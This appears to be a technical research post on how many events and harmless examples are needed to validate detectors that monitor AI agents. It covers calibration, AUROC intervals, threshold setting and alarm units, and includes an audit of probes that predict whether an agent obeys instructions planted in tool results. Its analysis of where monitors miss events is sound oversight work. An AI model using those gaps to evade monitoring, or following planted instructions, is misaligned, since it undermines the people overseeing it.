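The figure of 16 comes from a loose target, an interval from 0.62 to 1.62 for the ratio of the true rate to the predicted rate. Riley and colleagues accept it because, even at the upper end, the true rate would be only 1.1 percentage points above the predicted one. That reasoning doesn't carry over to dangerous AI behaviour. At one event per 100,000 actions, even a tenfold error is tiny in percentage points, but a company that plans for 10 incidents a month and gets 100 has a serious problem. For such rare events, the estimate of the ratio has to be reasonably precise.

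Its precision is easy to calculate. For n actions and prevalence φ, the standard error of the logarithm of O/E is

√((1 − φ)/(nφ)).

The product nφ is the expected number of events, and for rare events 1 − φ is very close to 1. The standard error is therefore about 1/√events, however many harmless actions the sample contains. With 100 events it is 0.1, so the 95% interval extends 0.196 either way on the logarithmic scale. On the original scale, this is a factor of e^0.196, or about 1.2, in either direction.

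| Events | 95% interval for O/E: measured value divided or multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 |
| 25 | 1.48 |
| 52 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 1.10 |

The formula assumes a random sample of real traffic in which reviewers have found every event. Events collected separately, such as Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, have no meaningful O/E because nobody knows how many actions they were drawn from. If reviewers find only 80 of 100 events, a perfectly calibrated detector will appear to overestimate the danger, with an O/E of 0.80 and an interval that ends just below 1.

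The formula for the slope also becomes simpler when events are rare and all the predicted probabilities are small:

standard error of the slope ≈ 1/(s × √events),

where s is the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds among the events. The full formula weights each case by p(1 − p), where p is its probability of being an event. When p is small, this weight is almost equal to p, and weighting all cases by p gives the same spread of predictions as the events alone.

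A better detector usually has a larger s. If the log-odds follow one bell curve for events and another of equal width for harmless examples, s can be calculated from the AUROC. Estimating the slope with an interval 0.2 wide then takes about 270 events at an AUROC of 0.80, 117 at 0.90 and 71 at 0.95. A good detector of rare events could therefore need fewer than 100 events even for the slope, the most demanding of the four measures.

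The accuracy of these figures depends on the bell-curve assumption, which the 2024 article recommends only as a last resort. In the heart valve example, assuming a bell curve gave 307 events, compared with 177 from a distribution fitted more closely to the model's predictions. But a bell curve judged by eye from a published graph gave too few patients, 4,555 instead of 9,835.

To illustrate net benefit, suppose an invented detector has a sensitivity of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and the team considers one catch worth 4,000 false alarms. A million actions will include about 10 dangerous ones, and the detector will catch 7.5 of them on average. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, which offset 2.5 catches. The net benefit is therefore 5 catches per million actions. A perfect detector would achieve 10, so the standardised value is 0.5. Measuring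 this value with an interval 0.2 wide takes about 96 events, or 9.6 million actions.

### When calibration matters

Calibration matters when people or programs treat the scores as probabilities. A company might add up the scores of last month's actions to estimate how many were dangerous, or calculate its alarm threshold from costs. The team in the last example should raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger is above roughly one in 4,000. If the scores are ten times too high, the team will send reviewers many actions that aren't worth checking.

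Van Calster and colleagues proved that acting on the cases above a threshold of this kind has an expected net benefit at least as high as acting on every case or on none, provided that among all cases given the same probability, events occur at exactly that rate. A correct average prediction and a calibration slope of 1 aren't enough to guarantee this.

A team can skip checking calibration if its detector only raises alarms at a fixed threshold that was chosen from measured error rates. Doubling every score and the threshold would ruin the calibration without changing any alarms. The detector in Anthropic's auto mode answers yes or no, so it has no probabilities to calibrate. The relevant measures for such detectors are sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and perhaps net benefit. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) cites work that extends the tailored calculations to models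 with a fixed threshold.

Snell and colleagues think researchers should nearly always assess calibration. This is sensible in medicine, where doctors discuss the predicted risks with patients, but it would require a team with a yes-or-no detector to collect many more events. Calibration was the reason the covid-19 study needed 408.

A team may not even need a precise estimate of net benefit. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, question the use of interval widths for net benefit, because the decision depends only on whether acting on every case, on none, or on those the model flags has the highest net benefit. Their method simulates many plausible values for the model's true performance and, for each one, a study of the planned size. One of their rules is based on how often the study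 would identify the best option, and another on how much net benefit the extra information would be expected to add. In their covid-19 example, the second rule required far fewer patients than measuring calibration precisely did.

Simulating many plausible values also means researchers don't have to assume a single value for the performance they are about to measure, as the earlier calculations require. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that if researchers already knew that value, they would not need the study.

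The hypothetical detector's false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching a quarter of the events, so it is worth running if its sensitivity is above 25%. If the other figures are well established, ten events could be enough to show that it exceeds this threshold. If the detector catches eight of the ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 49% to 94%. That is entirely above 25%, but too wide to be much use as an estimate of the sensitivity itself.

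### Whether to keep 100 as a minimum

The best argument for keeping the rule is that it requires no assumptions. A team testing a new detector rarely knows how its scores will be distributed in real use, and the heart valve example shows how much a wrong guess can matter. A team could also choose assumptions that make the data it already has look sufficient. Riley and colleagues call the old rules a starting point, and they encourage researchers to collect more data than the formulas require when they can. For rare events, 100 is also about the right number for several measures. It is enough to estimate O/E to within a factor of about 1.2, and often enough to estimate AUROC reasonably precisely.

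There is little reason to require 100 events, though, because precision improves gradually, with no threshold at 100. Going from 52 events to 100 narrows the range for O/E from a factor of 1.31 to a factor of 1.22, a modest gain for about twice the work. A team with 52 real events should report them with an interval instead of discarding them or waiting for 48 more.

One hundred events are also too few to justify a strong claim about sensitivity. If a detector catches all 100, we can say with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 97%.

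The rule's other minimum, 100 non-events, is far too small for a detector that will check millions of actions. If the detector flags none of 100 harmless examples, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in every million harmless actions.

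## How precisely AUROC can be measured and what it leaves out

Testers who summarise a detector's performance in one number usually choose AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), one of the four measures in the medical criteria. To draw the curve, they lower the threshold step by step from the highest score to the lowest and plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each step.

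### Thousands of pairs, few events

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains to radiologists why the AUROC equals the share of pairs, each with one abnormal and one normal scan, that are ranked correctly. In its example, one reader rated 109 scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one gives 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan was rated higher in 2,642 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC was 0.893.

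If those pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.006. Hanley and McNeil calculated 0.032, more than five times as large. By their calculation, about 100 independent pairs would have given about the same precision.

The pairs are related because each example appears in many of them. In the invented test with 20 events and 1,000 harmless examples, each event appears in 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs. One event that scores below nearly all the harmless examples can therefore lower the AUROC by almost 0.05. Collecting another 9,000 harmless examples would add 180,000 pairs, but the test would still include only 20 events from which to estimate how much events vary.

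### The Hanley–McNeil formula

Write A for the AUROC, m for the number of events and n for the number of harmless examples. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which they took from earlier work by Bamber, is

variance = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(mn).

The first term, A(1 − A), is the variance of one pair's score, which is 1 if the event ranks higher and 0 if it doesn't. If the pairs were independent, it would be the only term.

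Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen events both outscore the same harmless example. If the two comparisons were independent, this would be A², so Q₁ − A² is their covariance. It is multiplied by m − 1 because each pair of an event and a harmless example shares its harmless example with m − 1 other pairs.

Q₂ is the chance that one random event outscores two random harmless examples. Q₂ − A² is the covariance between the outcomes of two pairs that share an event, and each pair shares its event with n − 1 others.

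As n grows, the first two terms, once divided by mn, approach zero. The third approaches (Q₂ − A²)/m, which adding more harmless examples cannot reduce.

Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed. For planning, Hanley and McNeil assumed exponential distributions, which give Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For AUROCs of 0.8 or more, the resulting standard errors were slightly larger than those from the other distributions they tried.

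At an AUROC of 0.95, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025, so with unlimited harmless examples the variance is 0.0231/m. The 95% margin is then about ±0.03 for 100 events (a standard error of 0.015), ±0.04 for 50 and ±0.07 for 20. With 20 events, the margin is already ±0.07 with only 1,000 harmless examples.

### Why other formulas give smaller errors

Each event has a placement value, which is the share of harmless examples it outscores. The AUROC is the average of these values, so with unlimited harmless examples, its variance is the variance of the placement values divided by the number of events, m. The formulas differ only in the variance they assume for placement values.

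AUROC estimates vary most when each event outscores either all the harmless examples or none of them. The AUROC then behaves exactly like a sensitivity, with variance A(1 − A)/m, where A is the AUROC and m is the number of events. In *Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve*, Cortes and Mohri consider this maximum too loose to be much use, but they also consider the exponential curves a strong assumption that may not hold. Their own method gives equal weight to every ranking with the same number of classification errors, and this assumption is hardly weaker.

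A popular compromise comes from Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*. As Cho, Matthews and Harel (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, describe it, the method keeps the exponential curves but replaces both group sizes in the top line of the Hanley–McNeil formula with their average. The medical criteria use this version. Riley and colleagues write the standard error as

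√( A(1 − A) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − A)/(2 − A) + (N/2 − 1)A/(1 + A)] / (N²φ(1 − φ)) ),

where N is the total number of cases and φ the prevalence, so that N²φ(1 − φ) is the same as mn. They chose it because it had done well in simulations and because, in their view, it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. The second reason is doubtful. Multiplying A(1 − A) by the two fractions gives Q₁ − A² and Q₂ − A² for exponential curves, so the assumption is still there.

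With equal numbers of events and harmless examples, the two formulas agree. With few events and many harmless examples, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives full weight to the variation among events, while Newcombe's formula averages it with the much smaller variation among harmless examples. For 100 events at an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is 0.015 under Hanley–McNeil and 0.011 under Newcombe. For the heart valve model, the criteria required 77 events to measure the AUROC, whereas the Hanley–McNeil formula would require about 110.

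A smaller figure still comes from Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, who assume that the scores follow a normal curve in each group. Here are the 95% margins at an AUROC of 0.95 with unlimited harmless examples:

| Method | 20 events | 50 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | ±0.096 | ±0.060 | ±0.043 |
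| Hanley–McNeil | ±0.067 | ±0.042 | ±0.030 |
| Newcombe | ±0.049 | ±0.031 | ±0.022 |
| Normal curves of equal spread | ±0.043 | ±0.027 | ±0.019 |

Which row applies depends on how much the events' scores vary. If both groups' scores are normally distributed but the events' scores are spread twice as widely, the standard error for 100 events rises from 0.010 to 0.015, almost exactly the Hanley–McNeil figure. A formula by Obuchowski, which *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* uses for planning, also gives 0.015. Dangerous actions range from blatant to barely objectionable, so their scores are quite likely to vary widely, and Hanley–McNeil is the safer choice for planning a detector test.

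Even then, the planned precision is for a typical test, and an unlucky one will be less precise. In a thesis at the University of Western Ontario, Lu found that the usual formulas give too few cases because they don't account for the probability of reaching the planned precision.

### Intervals for an AUROC close to 1

After the test, nobody has to guess the shape of the curves, because the placement values are there to be measured. DeLong's method, the standard one, uses

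variance = (variance of the events' placement values)/m + (variance of the harmless examples' placement values)/n,

where a harmless example's placement value is the share of events that outscore it. Pavlou and colleagues report that it performed best in simulation studies.

The formula can still be unreliable with few events. Suppose that 19 of 20 events each outscore 99% of the harmless examples and the last outscores only 20%. The AUROC is 0.95, and the events' part of the formula gives a standard error of 0.04. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.87 to 1.03, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If the sample had not included the low-scoring event, the AUROC would have been 0.99 and this part of the standard error would have been zero.

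When the true AUROC is near 1, an estimate can fall far below it but only slightly above it, so symmetric confidence intervals fit poorly. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* (Kottas, Kuss and Zapf, 2014) reports simulated studies of 20 diseased and 20 healthy people with a true AUROC of about 0.9. Three kinds of symmetric 95% interval contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time.

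The usual remedy is to calculate the interval for ln(A/(1 − A)), which has no upper limit, and convert its ends back to values of A. In the example with one weak event, this gives 0.79 to 0.99. These intervals performed well in simulations by Kottas and colleagues. When one group was nine times the size of the other, they still contained the true value almost 95% of the time. They did worse when the two groups' scores had different spreads.

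Kottas and colleagues also tried calculating confidence intervals by treating the AUROC as a simple proportion of all the cases, which requires only the published AUROC and the total sample size. This worked when the two groups were the same size, but when one was nine times as large as the other, the median share of intervals containing the true value dropped to 76%. For a detector test with 20 events and 1,000 harmless examples, this method would treat all 1,020 cases as equally informative.

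Testers can also bootstrap a confidence interval by resampling both the events and the harmless examples and taking the middle 95% of the resulting AUROCs. If several events come from one session, they should resample whole sessions. *Pupillometry for pain assessment in noncommunicating children* similarly resampled patients, each of whom had several measurements. The bootstrap does not protect against a poor model of the scores, though. In *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026), some intervals for a model-based AUROC contained the true value too rarely when the model fit badly.

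None of these methods works when every event outscores every harmless example. DeLong's variance is zero, ln(A/(1 − A)) is infinite, and every bootstrap sample gives an AUROC of 1. A lower limit can still be found if there are at least as many harmless examples as events, because each of the m events can then be paired with a different harmless example. These pairs are independent, so the chance that the event scores higher in all of them is Aᵐ, and perfect separation is at most that likely. The exact formula behind the rule of three therefore applies here too. At 95% confidence, perfect separation shows that the AUROC is at least 0.86 with 20 events and at least 0.97 with 100.

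### What an AUROC of 0.95 leaves open

A team could measure an AUROC very precisely and still not know how many events its detector would catch. Suppose harmless examples' scores follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and events' scores follow one with mean d and standard deviation s. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√(1 + s²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x. If z is the threshold that gives the chosen false-alarm rate, the sensitivity is Φ((d − z)/s). For equal spreads, s is 1 and an AUROC of 0.95 requires d = 2.33. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33 as well, right in the middle of the events, so the detector catches half of them.

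Each column below describes a detector with an AUROC of exactly 0.95:

| False-alarm rate | Events half as spread out | Equal spread | Events twice as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% caught | 75% caught | 85% caught |
| 1% | 16% caught | 50% caught | 75% caught |
| 0.1% | 0.6% caught | 22% caught | 62% caught |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which still means a thousand false alarms per million harmless actions, the detector in the first column would miss almost every event. Yet it would look the best on paper, because its events have similar scores and 100 of them would be enough to measure its AUROC to within ±0.01.

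Real scores may not follow normal curves at all. If the scores of the deception probe in *AgentDecept* had followed normal curves with equal spreads, the probe would have caught about 71% of events at a 1% false-alarm rate, instead of 18.9%. This comparison is rough because the test used mixed alarm units. The next section describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 events.

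Such results are possible because the AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from zero to 100%. Rates below 1% cover one hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under it. Suppose 1% of harmless examples, perhaps legitimate but alarming-looking system administration, score higher than every event, and the rest score lower than every event. The AUROC is then 0.99, but a threshold that allows 1% false alarms flags only those harmless examples and none of the events.

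The AUROC is also unaffected by prevalence, so it can be used to compare tests with different shares of events, but it doesn't show how many alarms will be real. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) therefore reports average precision alongside it. To calculate average precision, testers go down the ranking from the highest score, note at each event what share of the cases so far are events, and average those shares. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, has an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. The serious drawback for detectors is that average precision applies only to the prevalence in the test set, which is usually far higher than in real use.

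### Measuring only the useful part of the curve

Testers who know roughly how many false alarms they can tolerate have two better measures than the full AUROC. One is sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate. McNeil and Hanley (1984) recommended it to doctors as a single index and gave methods for putting confidence limits around any point on the ROC curve. The other is the partial AUROC, the area under a limited stretch of the curve, such as from zero to 1% false alarms. Dividing that area by the width of the stretch gives the average sensitivity over it. If scores for positive and negative examples follow normal curves of equal spread and the full AUROC is 0.95, the average sensitivity from zero to 1% false alarms is about 37%. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004), a practical review for radiologists, covers both measures.

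Sensitivity and partial AUROC both need many more events than the full AUROC to reach the same margin of error. With unlimited harmless examples, testers can set the threshold exactly, and sensitivity is then an ordinary proportion. For 100 events and a true sensitivity of 50%, its 95% margin is ±10 percentage points. On the same scale, the margin is about ±8 points for the partial AUROC and ±2 points for the full AUROC.

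The gap arises because placement values vary more between events in some measures than in others. In the full AUROC, most events have values between 0.9 and 1, so the estimate depends little on which events are sampled. At a single threshold, each event counts as either 0 or 1. In the partial AUROC, events that score below the top 1% of harmless examples count as 0 and the rest are spread between 0 and 1, so the values vary nearly as much as at a single threshold.

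Having few harmless examples also makes the threshold for a 1% false positive rate less certain. With 1,000 of them, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so a few odd cases can move it, though those ten scores have little effect on the full AUROC.

### Choosing between detectors with few events

AUROC's precision makes it useful early on, when a team has several candidate detectors, few events and no agreed threshold. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) defends its use for rare outcomes, arguing that other common measures suffer more and that its confidence intervals are straightforward to calculate. The defence is fair when the aim is to judge how well a detector ranks examples. An AUROC of 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.1 is enough to abandon a detector, whatever threshold the team might pick.

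Telling two good detectors apart is harder. According to Hanley and McNeil's tables, showing that an AUROC of 0.95 is better than one of 0.90, with an 80% chance of success, takes 228 events and 228 harmless examples for each detector. Those numbers assume that each detector has its own test set. Running both on the same examples is much more efficient, because an event that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Hanley and McNeil's sequel, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), takes this correlation, r, into account:

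variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂,

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. For two detectors with AUROCs near 0.95, each tested on 50 events of its own, the margin for the difference is ±0.06. If they share the 50 events and r is 0.8, it falls to less than ±0.03.

Two detectors with similar AUROCs can have ROC curves that cross, so that one is better at a 10% false alarm rate and the other at 0.1%. A team that will operate at 0.1% should compare the two at that rate before discarding either, even though the estimates there are rough.

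Reporting the highest AUROC among many classifiers also exaggerates performance. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) simulated a contest between independent classifiers that all had a true AUROC of 0.90, using 3,000 cases, of which only 51 were positive. The highest measured AUROC averaged 0.956. A team that tries many probes on the same 50 events and reports the best result will exaggerate in the same way, though by less if the probes are similar.

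## How many harmless examples an alarm threshold needs

After choosing a detector, a team has to set the alarm threshold. The rarer the events, the fewer false alarms the team can tolerate.

### The share of alarms that are real

With sensitivity Se, false-alarm rate F and prevalence φ, the share of alarms that are real is

Se × φ / (Se × φ + F × (1 − φ)).

Doctors call the share of alarms that are real the positive predictive value. Anthropic's auto mode had a measured sensitivity of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a million actions contain ten dangerous ones, and the detector catches 8.3 of them on average. It also raises about 4,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% of its alarms, or one in about 480, are real.

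Improving sensitivity so that the detector caught all ten events would raise the share only to 0.25%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.04% would raise it to 2%.

Computer intrusion detection has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 in every 100,000 records show an intrusion. If a detector flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real if it caught every intrusive record, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, at most 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate.

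The 0.4% itself is fairly precise. If auto mode wrongly blocked 40 of 10,000 calls, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54%. (Calls from the same session are probably related, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.) The other two figures are less certain. This table changes one at a time:

| Figure changed | Range | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.54% to 0.29% | 0.15% to 0.28% |
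| Sensitivity | 70% to 91% | 0.18% to 0.23% |
| Prevalence | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% to 2% |

The ranges in the first two rows are confidence intervals. The range for prevalence is an assumed tenfold error in either direction, which is plausible when the published rates come from detectors that may miss events. More harmless examples would narrow the range in the first row, but the uncertainty in prevalence would still leave the share of alarms that are real uncertain by a factor of 100.

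### From review capacity to a false-alarm limit

If an agent takes N actions a day and reviewers can check R alarms, the highest false-alarm rate they can handle is approximately

F = R/N − Se × φ.

The last term accounts for the reviews that real alarms use up. With a million actions and 200 reviews a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.019%, or one harmless action in about 5,200. About eight of the 200 alarms would be real if the detector still caught 83% of events at such a strict threshold. A detector with auto mode's false-alarm rate would produce 4,000 alarms a day, 20 times as many as the reviewers could check.

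A team might also want a minimum share of its alarms to be real. For at least half to be real, false alarms cannot outnumber real ones, so F can be at most Se × φ, or about one in 120,000.

Auto mode can tolerate far more false alarms because nobody reviews most of them. According to Anthropic, the agent usually just retries once after a false alarm, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A detector that stopped the whole session at every alarm would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

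### Setting a threshold that keeps to the limit

Choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of a sample of harmless examples keeps the true false-alarm rate below 5% only about half the time. This is because the chosen threshold is about as likely to be too low as too high, compared with the one that would flag exactly 5% of all harmless cases. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them harmless. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-alarm rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and averages the results, did no better.

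Their alternative, Neyman–Pearson classification, is named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whose theory of hypothesis testing limits one type of error and then makes the other as rare as possible. For detectors, the limited error is the false alarm, and the team wants the highest sensitivity the limit allows.

The method uses the sorted scores of harmless examples (their order statistics). Here α is the false-alarm limit, and δ, usually 5%, is the accepted chance of exceeding it.

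1. Train the detector and make no further changes to it.
2. Score m harmless examples that played no part in training, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. For each rank r, calculate the chance that the r-th highest score is too low to serve as the threshold.
4. Choose the largest r for which this chance is at most δ. Raise an alarm only when a score is strictly above the r-th highest.

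The third step works without any assumption about the shape of the scores. Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all harmless examples exceed. Nobody knows what it is, but each example in the sample has probability α of exceeding it. The r-th highest score is too low only if fewer than r examples exceed this unknown score, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

chance of breaking the limit = Σ C(m, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)^(m − j), summed from j = 0 to r − 1.

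The strictest threshold available is the highest score in the sample, with r = 1. The formula then reduces to (1 − α)ᵐ, the chance that no example in the sample exceeds the unknown score. If this is above δ, no score in the sample can serve as the threshold. The minimum number of harmless examples is therefore

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the same formula as for a detector that catches every event in a test, with false alarms in place of misses. At 95% confidence it gives:

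| False-alarm limit | Independent harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The reviewers who can check 200 alarms a day need about 15,600 examples to certify their limit of 0.019%. This minimum applies only to the examples held out to set the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that training examples have no such minimum, though their number affects how well the detector separates events from harmless examples.

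Teams can use the same method to limit misses instead of false alarms, but then they need that many examples of the event itself. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 records that included 60 events. Their best forecaster could keep the miss rate below 20%, with 90% confidence, if users accepted false alarms in up to 40% of the records without a mass killing.

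### What more examples buy

A team with only the minimum number of examples has to use the highest score as its threshold, which usually keeps false alarms well below the limit and costs sensitivity. More examples allow a lower threshold. The next table assumes a 1% limit and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 whose scores follow normal curves of equal spread:

| Harmless examples | Threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
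|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 47% |

With unlimited examples the sensitivity would be 50%. Since harmless examples are cheap, there is little reason to stop at 299.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) shows how much a threshold based on a small sample can vary. Deng tested detectors of defects in photographs of manufactured parts, and set each threshold from 150 photographs of defect-free parts. That is enough to support a 2% limit on the false-alarm rate, but even a threshold set at the highest score gives only 78% confidence of meeting a 1% limit. With a 10% limit, one detector had an average AUROC of 0.974 on one type of photograph. Across three random splits of the data, its AUROC varied by about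 0.006, while its sensitivity to small defects ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

In another of Deng's data sets, one of six thresholds produced 12.3% false alarms, above the 10% limit. The method allows some thresholds to exceed the limit, so a team should still measure the false-alarm rate on fresh examples.

Some published thresholds come with a similar but weaker guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of AI agents that together probe a computer network while each one looks harmless. To limit false alarms to 1%, it sets the threshold at the third-highest score from 299 harmless streams of traffic. Averaged over many possible samples, this gives a false-alarm rate of 3/300, or 1%. But for any one sample, the binomial formula gives a 42% chance that the true rate is above 1%. The average guarantee, which comes from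 a method called conformal prediction, suits someone who sets many thresholds, but a company that relies on one for months should want the stronger guarantee.

Both guarantees assume that the harmless examples are all harmless. Dangerous actions in the sample tend to score high, which pushes the threshold up. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that this kind of mislabelling makes the method too strict, and gives a correction. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 299 ordinary actions will almost never include one, but a sample of 300,000 unchecked actions, the number needed for a 0.001% limit, would include about three. Any of these could have the highest score, so somebody has to check the highest-scoring actions by hand.

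A yes-or-no detector such as auto mode produces no scores to sort, so its owners can only count false alarms and calculate an upper limit on the false alarm rate. If they count 40 false alarms in 10,000 harmless examples, the exact one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.52%.

### What counts as one alarm

All these limits apply to whatever the team has chosen as its alarm unit. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, and a task consists of ten actions with independent results, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is

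1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If each harmless action has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, a task with 20 actions has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Related actions tend to trigger alarms together, which lowers this figure. For tasks with ten actions, the share with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, if every action in some tasks triggers an alarm and no action in the others does, to 50%, if no task has more than one alarm. Measuring the rate per action more precisely cannot show where in that range the true rate per task lies.

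At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 independent checked calls would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the software company Gusto, include a block. At the same rate, independent false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of 26 checked calls. But the 10% includes correct blocks, and it can't be converted into a rate per call without the number of calls per session.

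The solution is to choose the alarm unit first, such as a session, and take the highest score in each unit. To limit false alarms to 1% of sessions, a team needs 299 independent harmless sessions, however many actions they contain. *SwarmReconGuard* takes this approach, counting one alarm decision per stream of traffic. The sampled sessions must also be about as long as those in real use, because longer sessions have more chances to produce a high score.

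The share of alarms that are real can depend heavily on how alarms are counted. One hospital program warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by giving every patient a new score every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. When alarms were counted once per visit, 13% to 26% were real. When every score was counted separately, and an alarm was considered real only if sepsis began within four hours, the share fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have had to check 24 to 69 of these alarms to find one real case.

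Most of that fall came from the four-hour deadline. Counting sepsis at any later point in the visit brought the share for individual scores back up to between 13% and 26%. Teams testing AI detectors face the same choice of time window whenever an alarm comes before the dangerous action, as with detectors that predict what an agent is about to do.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap in 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing the program for eight hours after each alarm, a common remedy for excessive alarms, the AUROC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing. They think early false alarms were silencing later, correct ones. A company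 that silences repeated alarms within a session therefore has to test the detector with the silencing switched on.

### Gao's audit of activation detectors

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied these ideas to detectors that use a language model's activations. The audit, by a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, covers four settings:

- **High-stakes inputs.** The detector judges whether a message describes a situation in which a lot is at stake.
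- **Refusals.** It predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before the model has written anything.
- **Planted instructions.** In the test environment AgentDojo, an agent reads a tool result containing an instruction from an attacker. The detector predicts whether the agent will carry it out.
- **Web task failures.** In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software through a browser. The detector predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

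Only the third involves an agent taking a dangerous action, but setting a threshold works the same way in all four. Gao compared a detector based on the visible text, a probe based on activations, and a combination of the two. The thresholds came from the order-statistic method at 95% confidence, with limits of 5% and 10%, and Gao fixed them before looking at test performance at those thresholds. These are the results for the combined detector:

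| Setting | Harmless examples for the threshold | AUROC | 5% limit: false alarms | 5% limit: sensitivity | 10% limit: false alarms | 10% limit: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Web task failures | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

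Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, adding them to the text detector raised sensitivity from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals. Still, no detector in any setting reached Gao's target of 80% sensitivity at both limits.

In AgentDojo, a second version of the probe averaged the activations over the whole request. It had the highest AUROC in that setting, 0.922, but caught none of the 38 events at the threshold for the 5% limit. Thirty-eight events are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, but if the true sensitivity had been above 7.6%, the probe would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all.

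Part of the gap between those two figures arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while Gao counted alarms by case. The agent made ten attempts at each case, and Gao set the threshold using the highest score among each case's harmless attempts. This raises the threshold, because each extra attempt gives harmless behaviour another chance to score high. A case counted as an event if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once, and as a catch if any attempt in which it did so raised an alarm. When Gao used only the first attempt at each case, the text detector caught 5 of 14 events at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 with all ten.

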